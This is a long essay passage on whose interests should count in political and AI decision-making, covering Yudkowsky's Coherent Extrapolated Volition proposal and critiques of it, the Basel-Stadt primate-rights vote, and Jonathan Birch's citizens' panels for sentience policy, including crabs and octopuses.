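If 1,000 units are at stake, both councillors should support the ban, even though they disagree about who is reasonable. If only 50 are at stake, each should support it only if the objectors are unreasonable, so the first councillor, who thinks they are, votes yes and the second votes no. Under a strict rule, that disagreement would have decided their votes in both cases. So when a mistake would be worst for the hens, letting high stakes override objections makes it less important who counts as reasonable.

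The weaker principle also avoids most of Estlund's problem. Barrett and Schmidt allow for uncertainty about public justification itself, so they do not need every reasonable person to accept it. If Copp rejects the principle, his objection is a reason to give it somewhat less weight, without anyone having to declare him unqualified.

### Which credences are rational?

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. If each person uses her own, the class of reasonable people depends on who is applying the test. On the island, a sect member who is nearly certain of her faith gives the seventy's views almost no chance of being right, so she will conclude that no reasonable person objects to the law against Saturday work. Averaging the islanders' credences would again raise the question of whose to include, which Barrett and Schmidt leave open.

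They suggest that the best philosophical basis is the range of credences that it is rational to have. They think more than one set of credences can be rational, but that some credences, such as high credence in a deeply racist view, may fall outside the range. The sect member's near certainty may fall outside it too, in which case the government can disregard her calculation.

She can respond as Estlund's critics would predict. The sect may believe that revelation is the best evidence and that only people who trust it have rational credences. Its members would then regard all of their own credences as rational, and nobody else's. The seventy might do the same with theirs. Both groups would be insular again, this time about rationality. Barrett and Schmidt could answer that one standard of rationality is correct, just as Estlund says that one account of the qualified is true.

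That answer is somewhat easier to defend here, because people who disagree about morality share many standards of evidence. The sect's members presumably judge medicines and weather forecasts much as their neighbours do. Shared standards can help establish whether hens feel pain, but they help less in deciding how likely it is that feeling pain is enough for moral status.

The council may not need to agree on that probability. If 1,000 units are at stake, everyone who puts the chance that hens matter above 6 per cent should support the ban, even if they consider the objectors reasonable. The council could then act if its members agreed only that lower estimates are irrational. A councillor who puts the chance at 1 per cent would object that her colleagues had settled the question by excluding her.

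## Whose wishes a superintelligent system should extrapolate

Some political liberals would justify a law to an unreasonable person by working out what that person would accept if they were reasonable. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future AI system, far more intelligent than any person and powerful enough to shape everyone's future, do something similar for all of humanity. He suggested that its first goal should be to do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured together, wherever those wishes agree.

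The proposal is only a sketch, and nobody knows how to build such a machine. A later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends this goal only for a project's second powerful system, after a first one with a more limited task.

### What Fred would want

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this will give him box B. Yudkowsky would have the machine treat harder questions the same way. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him, so the machine would not be helping Fred by killing Steve.

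The machine would model each person's mind, predict how that person's wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection, and look for agreement among the results. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Where the predicted wishes diverge, the machine should not interfere. In an example on Arbital, the machine should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object, but should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree about them.

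Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting procedure. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured a different procedure, or no machine at all, the system would replace itself or shut down. He wanted this provision because builders who wrote their own values into the machine would make their mistakes permanent. He suggests that if the ancient Greeks had done so, they might have committed the future to glorious deaths in battle.

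### Three reasons for counting only living humans

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose idealised wishes the machine works out and combines. Yudkowsky's base is every living human. In 2004 he proposed using the majority's extrapolated wishes to decide whether to add chimpanzees in the next round.

On Arbital he gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals at the start. First, we could be wrong to think that they matter. The extrapolated humans can still add them if people would decide to do so after long reflection, whereas including them now might make an error permanent. Second, even if we should care about animals' welfare, their extrapolated wishes might be alarming. For example, they might outvote humans and choose a world in which they become gods and rule over other, suffering animals. Third, not everyone cares about animals, and the builders want to avoid a fight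 over who controls the future. Living people are an obvious group to agree on, because they are the ones who can support the project or get angry about it. He calls this a Schelling point, a solution that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

He admits that the first two reasons would support extrapolating only the builders' wishes just as well. Including everyone else could be a mistake, and if it were right, the builders' own extrapolated wishes would add the rest of humanity later. Other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain something horrible, even if the builders ought to care about those people's welfare. So he needs the third reason to explain why the base should be larger than the builders but no larger than humanity.

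Adding animals later has some merit. In the earlier example of groups A and B, if A starts alone, its majority decides whether B joins, and can admit B whenever it changes its mind. If B has votes from the start, A's majority may be unable to remove it. But leaving the decision to A's majority is an advantage only if that majority ought to make it, and a smaller group within A would benefit even more from starting alone.

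Which mistake is worse also matters. Wrongly including animals would reduce people's influence over the future, perhaps greatly, while wrongly excluding them could leave animals to suffer for as long as the machine lasted if the extrapolated humans never corrected the mistake. How someone compares these losses depends on how much they think animals matter.

Yudkowsky also replies that if the extrapolated humans decide not to add animals, then adding them would not have been right. This relies on his view that "right" refers to what a speaker's own extrapolated self would want. But on that view, if a woman's extrapolated self still wanted to include animals after most other people's had decided against it, their decision would not show that she was mistaken.

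### Does it matter who can object?

Avoiding a fight is a serious aim. In New Caledonia, both sides accepted an electorate that neither considered ideal, partly to avoid more violence. A struggle over a superintelligent machine could be far more dangerous, and animals would suffer from it too.

But the ability to object has unattractive consequences as a moral ground for standing. A group could gain standing by becoming dangerous and lose it by being thoroughly subdued. If Swiss women had been unable to organise or complain, they would have had less reason to expect a vote, but their exclusion would have been at least as unjust.

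Yudkowsky does not apply the test to humans anyway. He would include small children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and frozen bodies if anyone can revive them. On Arbital he explains that ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring the dead, that these people will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The last three reasons also support including animals, since dogs and hens will be present in the future, many dog owners would take offence if their dogs were left out, and "every living vertebrate" is a fairly simple boundary.

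He leaves out the dead partly because they can't object. He writes that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living, once their wishes are extrapolated, could still decide to include him.

An anonymous commenter on the same page challenges the third reason on its own terms. The commenter imagines people who would give equal weight to every human who has ever lived, or to every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate, or who would weight people by their present influence. Neither these options nor equal weight for the living stands out enough to end the argument. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter suggests, one should give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to fight, since they would lose most of their present influence. This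 is a good objection, because the project would need these people's cooperation most.

The 2004 paper contains a better argument for including all humans. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build the machine but fear ruining the future through their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in their position. He would never agree to implement the Koran, so they advise him to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world. They then realise they should follow the same advice. Yudkowsky says he chose his own approach by asking what he would want such programmers to do.

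This gives builders a reason to include people who could never threaten them. It works because each side already accepts the other's people as candidates for inclusion. A vegan might advise a team of meat-eaters to include animals, but the team would probably reject that advice as firmly as the atheist would reject the Koran. The method finds rules that people with different religions or politics can accept, but it is less useful when they disagree about which beings matter.

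### A veto for the builders

Extrapolating the wishes of all living humans might still produce something dreadful. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines that 90 per cent of humanity, under any reasonable extrapolation, would still approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The system's builders and their supporters are in the other 10 per cent, and they want to be fair to the majority but also to the artificial people.

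He suggests a check in three stages. The machine first extrapolates everyone's wishes. It then extrapolates the wishes of only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. As a group, these extrapolated contributors can approve or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone's wishes again, but removes any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors then approve or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the machine shuts down safely and the builders reconsider.

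The machine would also remove some strategic reasoning. The extrapolated public must not tailor its wishes to get past the check, and the contributors must not reject a tolerable result in the hope of getting one they like better. The contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

A simpler safeguard in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper was a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He recognised that even a tolerant judge might reject a good outcome, just as many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Extrapolating the contributors' wishes should reduce this problem, since their judgement would no longer be limited by their current beliefs, but it gives a small, self-selected group a veto over the rest of humanity.

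Yudkowsky defends the removal of uncaring people as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others disregard him. This is a fair answer to a would-be dictator, but its implications are less clear for someone who treats all humans well but would enslave artificial people. If artificial people count as "others", the machine should remove the part of him that would enslave them. If they don't, he stays, and the fallback fails to protect the beings whose suffering made it seem necessary. If animals also count, the fallback might remove some part of nearly everyone who eats them.

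The check also weakens the second reason for leaving animals out. If the contributors could reject an alarming result, the machine could start by extrapolating both animals and humans, and fall back to humans alone if necessary. Yudkowsky considers this and rejects it only because animals aren't sponsoring the project or deciding whether to allow it, so his argument again depends on who is able to object.

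### One per cent who want to do harm

Even after deciding whose wishes to extrapolate, designers must find a way to combine wishes that conflict. On Arbital, Yudkowsky pointed to the moral parliament as a model for handling disagreement, because a minority that cares intensely about one question can concentrate its influence there. He argued that an animal-rights activist would then not need to seize control of the machine, since most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such advanced technology.

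Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in the version where, if the bargaining fails, one participant chosen at random gets to control everything. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary participant and having nothing is worth 0. One per cent of the participants sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as the good future is good, so it is worth −100. If all the others would choose the good future, then failing to agree is worth

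0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary participant. She would do better to accept nothing at all. The 1 per cent can therefore demand that everything be used as they wish in exchange for not doing harm, and the other 99 per cent gain by agreeing.

If the harm were smaller, the method would still reward people for wanting to hurt others. If hell were only ten times as bad as the good future is good, failing to agree would be worth 0.89. The spoilers could then demand up to 11 per cent of everything, assuming that people's benefits rise in proportion to their resources. If 1 per cent of people wanted to keep everything but had no wish to hurt anyone, they could demand only 1 per cent.

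In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator rule. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. Thomas Cederborg observes that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, and thinks the result would have been far worse than extinction. His judgement depends on some people still wanting to hurt others after extrapolation. Extrapolation was supposed to remove wishes like Fred's hatred of Steve, but nobody can guarantee that it would remove them all.

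Cederborg's post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes giving each individual meaningful influence over whether the machine adopts preferences that concern her. If a man wished to torment his neighbour, the neighbour would then have a say in whether the machine adopted that wish. This seems a sensible protection for everyone whose wishes the machine extrapolates. If hens were not among them, the proposal would protect hens only if the builders counted them as individuals too.

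### Moret's argument against relying on goodwill

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret would include every sentient being. He counts a being as a candidate if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient. He would therefore treat uncertainty about whether crabs matter as a reason to include them, while Yudkowsky treats it as a reason to wait.

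Moret asks us to imagine two other bases, one containing only the head of the company that builds the machine and the other containing only men. After enough reflection, men might come to care about women's interests as much as their own. We would still reject a base of only men, because they might not, and women would suffer if they didn't. Moret thinks the same reasoning applies to a base of only humans.

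Moret argues that animals would be taking the greater risk. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and animals are more distant from us than other humans are. Humans have also caused animals immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. If men had kept women in conditions like those of factory farms, we would be much less willing to trust what men would want after reflection. Moret concedes that nobody knows how extrapolation would turn out. Ignorance and habit may explain much of how we have treated animals, and extrapolation is supposed to correct both. Even so, our treatment of animals seems a good reason not to rely entirely on that correction.

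Animals would be relying on how strongly people care about them. Suppose that 95 people would each gain 1 unit from a farm with 10,000 hens, and that five others would each lose 30 units because they hate what happens there. If the machine adds up these wishes, the objectors win by 150 to 95. If the farm were worth 2 units to each of the 95, the objectors would lose by 190 to 150. The hens' suffering is the same in both cases and affects the result only through the five people who care about it. Yudkowsky accepts that those people would have to use up some of their influence on the hens. He thinks this is fair to people who don't care, but it leaves those who do with less influence over other matters.

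Moret worries most about suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Humans might spread wild animals to other planets because they find nature beautiful, or run simulations so detailed that the minds in them can suffer. The machine might also create suffering programs as part of its own workings without anyone noticing. None of this requires cruelty. Under his proposal, beings would join the base once they existed, so their wish not to suffer would immediately count against whatever was hurting them. (Those already in the base would still decide which new beings came into existence.)

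Yudkowsky's second reason suggests an objection about predators, whose extrapolated wishes might be violent. Moret replies that the base would also include their victims' wishes, and that the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. This helps if the machine adds up wishes by strength. It would help much less under a bad bargaining rule like the one in Cederborg's example, where the spoilers get their power from the victims' fear. Moret calls the remaining risk from predators negligible and the risk from a humans-only base non-negligible, but estimates neither. The case for a larger base depends heavily on this comparison, which may be right.

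It is also hard to say what a squirrel would want if it could follow a moral argument. Moret answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that every sentient being at least wants good experiences and not bad ones. The second claim is plausible and may be enough to protect squirrels. Extrapolating a squirrel's other wishes requires a much bigger leap. Yudkowsky worried that an infant's wishes, extrapolated on their own, might never lead it to become anything like a human adult. A squirrel that had considered the arguments about who should govern would have even less in common with the original squirrel.

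Another objection is that including animals would be undemocratic, since most people would probably vote against it. Moret replies that this assumes only humans have a claim to representation, whereas under the all-affected principle animals have one too. He also argues that Yudkowsky's concern for powerless people counts against a humans-only base. If people had chosen a base centuries ago by asking whom it seemed natural to include, they would have left out many powerless humans. To the argument that a humans-only base is simpler, Moret replies that extrapolating just one person would be simpler still.

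The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that extrapolation would replace us with improved versions of ourselves. Moret answers that the machine would improve only its models of our minds and leave actual people and animals unchanged, unless the extrapolated wishes called for altering them. In that case, he thinks gradual enhancement could preserve a being's identity.

Moret is more hesitant about whether anyone should try his proposal in practice. A machine designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise that they were suffering. A more drastic error could reverse its goal, so that it did the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. Powerful people who want only humans in the base might also fight the plan and leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried it. This last worry is close to Yudkowsky's third reason, but here the fight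 matters because it could harm animals, which does not imply that they have a weaker claim to be included.

### What the builders must decide first

According to Seth Baum, anyone who wants a machine to follow the combined views of a group must make three choices. Yudkowsky and Moret disagree about one of them.

| Choice | What it settles | Yudkowsky's starting point | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
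| Standing | Whose views count | Living humans | All sentient beings |
| Measurement | How to find out their views | Models of what each would want with more knowledge and reflection | Asking them, or watching what they do |
| Aggregation | How to combine the views | Agreement, weighted by the strength of each wish | One individual, one vote |

Baum argues that builders can't leave these choices to the machine, because it can't find out what the group wants until the builders have made them. The machine can reconsider the choices later, but how it does so will depend on how the builders set it up. He compares this to how men cast the first votes to enfranchise women.

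How a system measures people's views can matter as much as whose views it counts. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6 per cent, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Some of the variation came from what the researchers asked about, but much of it seemed to come from their methods. Similarly, a machine that asks an environmentalist who drives fast how cars should be driven will infer different views than if it watches her drive.

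Idealising people's views still leaves a choice, because there are several ways to do it. Yudkowsky wants people's extrapolated selves to develop together, since he thinks company encourages kindness. Baum replies that groups also encourage conformity and favouritism, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. He also doubts that more reflection always improves a view. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children. Humanity would die out if everyone followed this conclusion, and Baum thinks common sense does better here than reflection. Benatar would disagree, and deciding between them requires a moral view of one's own.

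The way a machine combines views can also let a few people dominate the result. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a small group who kept sending it obscenities soon had it repeating them. Giving each person equal influence might have prevented this, but it would not have settled how to count animals, or artificial minds that can copy themselves.

Baum concludes that builders can't avoid moral decisions by deferring to society. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that builders have to make some initial moral choice. Some of these choices may be easier to correct later than others.

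### Would a revisable start be enough?

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He wrote that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the builders' choices would have a large effect even if they did not want them to. He argued that a good starting point need not be perfect if it can correct itself. He rejected a machine that gave each individual's wishes separate effect, because those wishes could never combine to rewrite the rules between individuals. A collective procedure could switch to an individual one, but not the other way round.

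This works well for mistakes that the people in the base would recognise. If the builders chose a poor way to measure wishes, most people's extrapolated selves would replace it, provided they could see that it was poor. Whether it works for standing depends on how much people change their minds. Suppose again that sixty of A's hundred members want to keep B out. If reflection persuades eleven of them to change sides, B is included whether the procedure starts with A alone or with A and B together. If it persuades only five, A and B together would keep B in by 95 to 55, but A alone would keep B out by 55 to 45, even though the procedure is fully revisable.

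Revision can also make the base smaller. Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. When a reader suggested putting some rights beyond the majority's reach, Yudkowsky refused to build any in, saying that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. Most of us would probably do no better. But the right to remain in the base differs from the others because people who lose it also lose their chance to correct the mistakes that affect them.

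He also conceded that different reasonable starting points might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. The machine could then look for an endpoint that stood out, guided by what humane philosophers would think of it after extrapolation. If several remained, he would accept any that was a nice place to live, though the endpoints might differ on whether a place is nice for its hens.

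Builders could at least find out how much depends on whose wishes they choose to extrapolate. Before the machine acted, they could have it predict the results for several groups, such as the builders alone, all living humans and all sentient beings. If all three predictions included a ban on cages for hens, the builders could support the ban without deciding which group was the right one. They would still have to choose which groups to compare, and, as Yudkowsky worried, seeing the results might tempt them to pick the group whose result they liked. The machine could reduce that temptation by reporting only where the predictions agreed. On everything else, the builders would have to choose a group and defend their choice with arguments about who ought to count.

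## Humans deciding what animals are owed

Nobody can yet build a machine that works out what hens or monkeys would want on reflection, so people have to decide what animals are owed. Parliaments usually make these decisions, but on 13 February 2022 voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt decided whether apes, monkeys and lemurs should have fundamental rights.

### Primates on the ballot

The Basel-Stadt proposal would have guaranteed non-human primates a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity in the cantonal constitution. According to the official voting booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022), it covered between 300 and 500 species, and its supporters collected 3,080 valid signatures. It offered primates no vote or seat in parliament, so it concerned how much their interests should count, not whether they should have standing.

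The cantonal parliament had declared the proposal invalid in 2018, but the canton's constitutional court overruled it a year later. In *The Swiss Primate Case*, Blattner and Fasel (2021), who had both helped draft the proposal, quote the court's view that cantons may "expand the circle of rights holders beyond the anthropological barrier". Six members of the parliament's presiding office then appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Taxpayers paid for the appeal, according to *Cantonal initiative "Basic rights for primates"* by Sentience, which campaigned for the proposal.

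In September 2020, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected the challenge to a Basel-Stadt initiative on fundamental rights for primates. Its press release, *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (2020), explains that a canton may protect more than the federal constitution does, and that the initiative would create special rights for primates rather than extend human rights to animals. The court also applied a rule that a proposal should go to the people if it can be interpreted lawfully, which in this case meant 104,720 voters, all of them human.

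Under the lawful reading, the new rights would directly bind only the canton and its municipalities, which kept no primates. The canton's only primates lived in a wildlife park and in Basel's zoo, which is a private company.

The campaigners argued that primates are self-aware, make plans and form friendships, but that the law let people injure and kill them for human purposes. The government replied that Switzerland already had one of the world's strictest animal welfare laws and that the change would not help any primate then living in the canton. It also feared that giving primates fundamental rights would dilute human rights and lead people to question whether the zoo should keep animals at all.

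Voters rejected the proposal by 38,150 to 12,895, or 74.7 per cent to 25.3 (Kanton Basel-Stadt, *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022*, 2022). Nobody appealed in time, so the government declared the result binding in March (Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, *Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022; kantonale Vorlagen; Validierung*, 2022).

The three-quarters of voters who rejected the right may have thought that primates matter. Someone could care a great deal about macaques and still vote against a right that would protect none of them. But the voters decided what status the constitution would give to primates, who could neither vote nor dispute the outcome. Proxy votes for every primate on earth would have reversed the result, but proxy votes for only those in the canton would not have, because the majority was 25,255, far more than the number of primates the zoo and the wildlife park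 could hold.

### Asking a question that experts can answer

Basel's voters had one chance to accept or reject a single rule for several hundred species. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2024) proposes a procedure for considering one risk at a time and revisiting it when the evidence changes. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. People disagree about which animals have this capacity and how much it matters. He thinks that, on every reasonable view, we should nevertheless not cause gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that results from an indefensible activity or a failure to take proportionate precautions.

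Nobody can prove that a crab is sentient. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends asking instead whether an animal is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. An animal is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. An animal is an investigation priority if it falls short of this but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and humans already treat it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch counts crabs, octopuses and adult insects as candidates, and spiders and snails as investigation priorities. The journal *Animal Sentience* published 21 commentaries on the précis in 2026.

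People who put a candidate animal at risk are negligent if they don't consider what precautions would be proportionate, though being a candidate does not entitle the animal to any particular protection. A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything still has a duty to consider such precautions.

Birch leaves it to experts to say which animals are sentience candidates. That judgement mixes science with values, as he acknowledges, because whether it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility of sentience is partly a moral question. The citizens who later consider precautions are not supposed to reopen the experts' judgement. He can reply that wrongly naming an animal a candidate leads only to an unnecessary discussion, which is a good reason to set the bar low. But the citizens will not discuss an animal that the experts wrongly leave out.

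### What Birch leaves to citizens

Once an animal is a candidate, Birch does not want experts to recommend a policy. His cautionary example is from March 2020, when scientific advisers urged the British government to close schools. They had implicitly judged that preventing a shortage of hospital beds justified the harm to children, and no democratic body had examined that judgement. Birch calls this the tyranny of expert values, and thinks moral philosophers would be no better placed to make such trade-offs for everyone else.

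Birch would give the trade-offs to a panel of at least 150 randomly selected citizens, who would discuss the evidence in groups of 10 to 25 and then vote together. Parliament could adopt, amend or reject their advice. He prefers panels to ordinary party politics because parties have strong reasons to favour beings who vote. A referendum avoids that problem but is hard to repeat every time new evidence appears.

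Birch was sceptical of such panels. He changed his mind after answering questions at public dialogues on genome editing, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics held in 2021 and 2022. The participants deferred to experts on science but often disagreed with them about values. A later expert report treated intensive farming as too entrenched to change, and Birch thinks the public was better able to judge whether that was true. His account is one person's impression of dialogues that had no power to decide anything, but it counts against the fear that citizens will simply repeat what experts tell them.

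The political philosopher Cristina Lafont worries instead that everyone outside the panel would have to accept its conclusions without having heard the reasons for them. If a panel became convinced that the law should make everyone vegan, imposing that view on an unconvinced public would be undemocratic, and in a referendum people would vote according to their own opinions. Birch accepts that nobody should defer to a panel on something so radical. He thinks parliaments can reasonably defer on narrower matters to which they give little attention, and he would want a referendum if a panel's advice contradicted a government's central policies. So a panel might change how people kill crabs, but it could hardly stop them from eating crabs unless public opinion had already moved a long way.

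### Four tests and a crab

A panel would judge each possible precaution by four tests. It must be permissible in principle, so it can't violate an absolute human right or depart too far from values people share. It must be adequate, which means reducing the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, reducing it as far as any permissible option would. It must be reasonably necessary, imposing no burdens beyond those needed to make it adequate. It must be consistent with how society treats similar risks, unless there is a good reason for the difference.

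Suppose a panel considers how restaurants should be allowed to kill crabs. The experts first explain why crabs might be owed moral consideration. There is good evidence that crabs learn by association, and hermit crabs seem to weigh the risk of injury against a possible reward. Crabs have small brains, but the coconut crab has about 250,000 nerve cells in each of two regions linked to learning and memory.

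The experts then describe what is known about killing crustaceans. In one experiment, intense nervous activity began when the animals entered boiling water and lasted from one to two and a half minutes. Electrically stunning crayfish before boiling them made the response much weaker but did not eliminate it. The stunning itself caused seizure-like activity, and nobody knows what that feels like. Trained staff can kill a crab with a spike in about ten seconds. The panel might compare four rules.

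| Rule | Likely effect on the crab | Test it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allow boiling alive | Possibly a minute or more of suffering | Adequacy |
| Stun, then boil | Probably less suffering, but perhaps not unconsciousness | Adequacy, if the remaining risk is too high |
| Stun, kill with a spike, then boil | A much quicker death | Reasonable necessity, if stunning alone is enough |
| Ban the sale of crab | No risk from slaughter | Reasonable necessity, if a gentler rule is enough |

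None of these rules violates an absolute human right, so all four probably pass the first test. The choice between the second and third depends on how much risk the panel will accept, which the experts can't decide for it. Birch himself favours the third rule because it is uncertain whether stunning makes the animal unconscious. Consistency may support him, because almost everyone would object to boiling a live chicken, and the panel would need evidence, not prejudice, to justify giving crabs much less protection.

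The list of options could also decide the result. Goodin had a similar worry, that a village could control its electorate by controlling its agenda. Experts chose the options for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and Birch found that they had apparently left out radical ones such as a very high carbon tax. He proposes publishing the list in advance and letting interested groups add any feasible option. Crabs would depend on a campaign group to add options for them.

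### How crabs and octopuses got into the Act

In the early 1990s, British officials protected only one invertebrate species, the common octopus, in scientific research. In 2021 the government was preparing a wider law on animal sentience, and its environment department asked a team led by Birch to review the evidence on cephalopods, which include octopuses and squid, and decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

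The team examined more than 300 studies using eight criteria. Some criteria concerned the nervous system, such as whether an animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and brain regions that combine information from several senses. Others concerned behaviour, such as whether it tends its wounds, weighs harms against rewards or seeks out painkillers when injured. The biologist Robyn Crook had let pygmy octopuses choose between chambers with different patterns on the walls. After receiving an injection of acid in the chamber they initially preferred, they avoided that chamber and came to prefer the one where they had received a local anaesthetic. They also scraped at the injured skin until the anaesthetic took effect. In another experiment, crayfish under stress avoided the lit parts of a maze, but explored them again after receiving an anti-anxiety drug used in humans.

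Birch's team had high confidence that octopuses met at least seven of the eight criteria. It found substantial evidence for crabs but very little for the group of shrimps that includes king prawns. The team still recommended covering all decapods, because officials in other departments would not know which suborder a shrimp belonged to. The government amended its bill accordingly when it published the review.

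The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers king prawns, which Birch regards only as an investigation priority, and leaves out bees, which he regards as candidates. This is partly because the department had limited the review to cephalopods, which already had some legal protection, and decapods, for which a well-organised group called Crustacean Compassion had been campaigning. Birch would have liked to consider more invertebrates, but he suspects the government might have ignored all the recommendations if they had been too broad to be politically possible.

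So crabs needed human supporters before the government asked experts about them. Research can work the same way. If scientists mostly study animals people already care about, the others will lack the evidence that might persuade people to care. Classifying an animal as an investigation priority partly remedies this, because missing evidence becomes a reason to look for more, but somebody still has to pay for the research. Birch suggests that companies wanting to farm such animals should pay for it.

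The Act requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, whose members a minister appoints. The committee can report on whether the government has paid due regard to the harm a policy might do to animals' welfare. A minister must respond to Parliament within three months, but ministers don't have to follow the committee's advice. The Act covers some invertebrates, including crabs, and ministers can extend it to others. It doesn't ban any way of treating animals, including boiling crabs alive, or give animals rights that someone could enforce in court on their behalf.

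### More than consideration

Some political theorists think animals are owed more than consideration. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens, because humans bred them to live in human society. They would give wild animals something like sovereignty over their habitats, and make animals such as city pigeons residents without full citizenship. They think people who know a particular dog or cow well can learn from its behaviour what it wants and help it take part in shared life, much as carers do for people with severe intellectual disabilities. This works best for animals that live closely with people, and less well for hens in a shed of 10,000, where nobody knows each bird.

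Robert Garner relies on the all-affected principle instead, and thinks someone should represent animals' interests when people make political decisions. Alasdair Cochrane, in *Sentientist Politics* (2018), also wants dedicated representatives for animals. Both proposals are easier to apply to hens than citizenship is, because a representative can argue for better conditions without knowing individual hens.

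These theorists agree that animals' interests matter but give different reasons for representing them, so they would include different animals in the electorate. If representation depends on membership of a society, a cow has a stronger claim than a wild salmon, but if it depends on being affected by a decision, the salmon may have the stronger claim when the decision is about a dam.

Birch would let the panel itself decide whether to add members who speak for animals, an idea he adapts from Cochrane. The added members would sit in every discussion group and have votes, so their number of votes could depend on the size of the groups. Suppose 70 of the original 150 members would ban boiling crabs alive and 80 would not, and one representative who supports the ban joins each group. If each group had 15 original members, there would be ten representatives and the vote would be tied. Smaller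 groups would add more representatives and give the ban a majority.

| Original members per group | Representatives added | Votes for the ban | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 76 | 80 |
| 15 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 15 | 85 | 80 |

The size of the discussion groups determines whether the ban passes here, though presumably nobody would choose that size to decide how much crabs should count. Some other rule could fix the number of representatives, but whoever wrote it would have to decide how crabs' interests compare with people's. Birch discusses a similar problem with attempts to measure everyone's well-being in common units. He sees no good reason to prefer any particular exchange rate between a dog's well-being and a person's.

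If the 80 opponents could foresee the result, they might refuse to add the representatives, like the founders in the economists' models who turn away a friend because of how the friend would vote. Birch reduces this risk by having the panel decide on new members first, when many people may not yet know what they think about the ban. Members might then agree that crabs should have someone to speak for them, simply because it seems fair. They could still refuse, but Birch thinks people will trust the result more if the panel chooses to expand than if someone forces it to.

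Birch applies the same principle to the panel's conclusions. Philosopher Peter Carruthers has said that a fixed point in his thinking is that invertebrates make no direct claims on us. Birch doubts that most people would agree. But if a panel decided, after proper deliberation, that there should be no limit on torturing octopuses, he would accept its verdict for public policy, though not in his private life. This is consistent with his respect for democracy, but it means that an octopus's protection ultimately depends on a human electorate.

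### Who checks the proxy?

Separating moral status from standing lets a panel agree to count a crab's pain even if its members disagree about whether crabs should be represented in the decision. It doesn't solve the problem of deciding what an animal's interests are and how much they weigh.

In the earlier example, group B had 50 members who all held the wide view. If B instead consists of 50 hens, they have no view about who should have standing, and the result depends on who chooses their proxies. If the 60 supporters of the narrow view choose people who share it, the narrow view wins by 110 to 40. If the 40 supporters of the wide view choose people who share theirs, the wide view wins by 90 to 60. Admitting B no longer guarantees its members any influence, because whoever appoints the proxies controls B's 50 votes.

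A rule that proxies must pursue the hens' interests would exclude someone who openly didn't care about them, but it would still allow honest disagreement. One proxy might oppose cages because hens can't spread their wings in them, while another might accept cages because they protect hens from foxes. A third might say hens have no interests that justify raising the price of eggs. Someone has to decide which of them represents the hens properly, and that person needs a view about what makes a hen's life go well.

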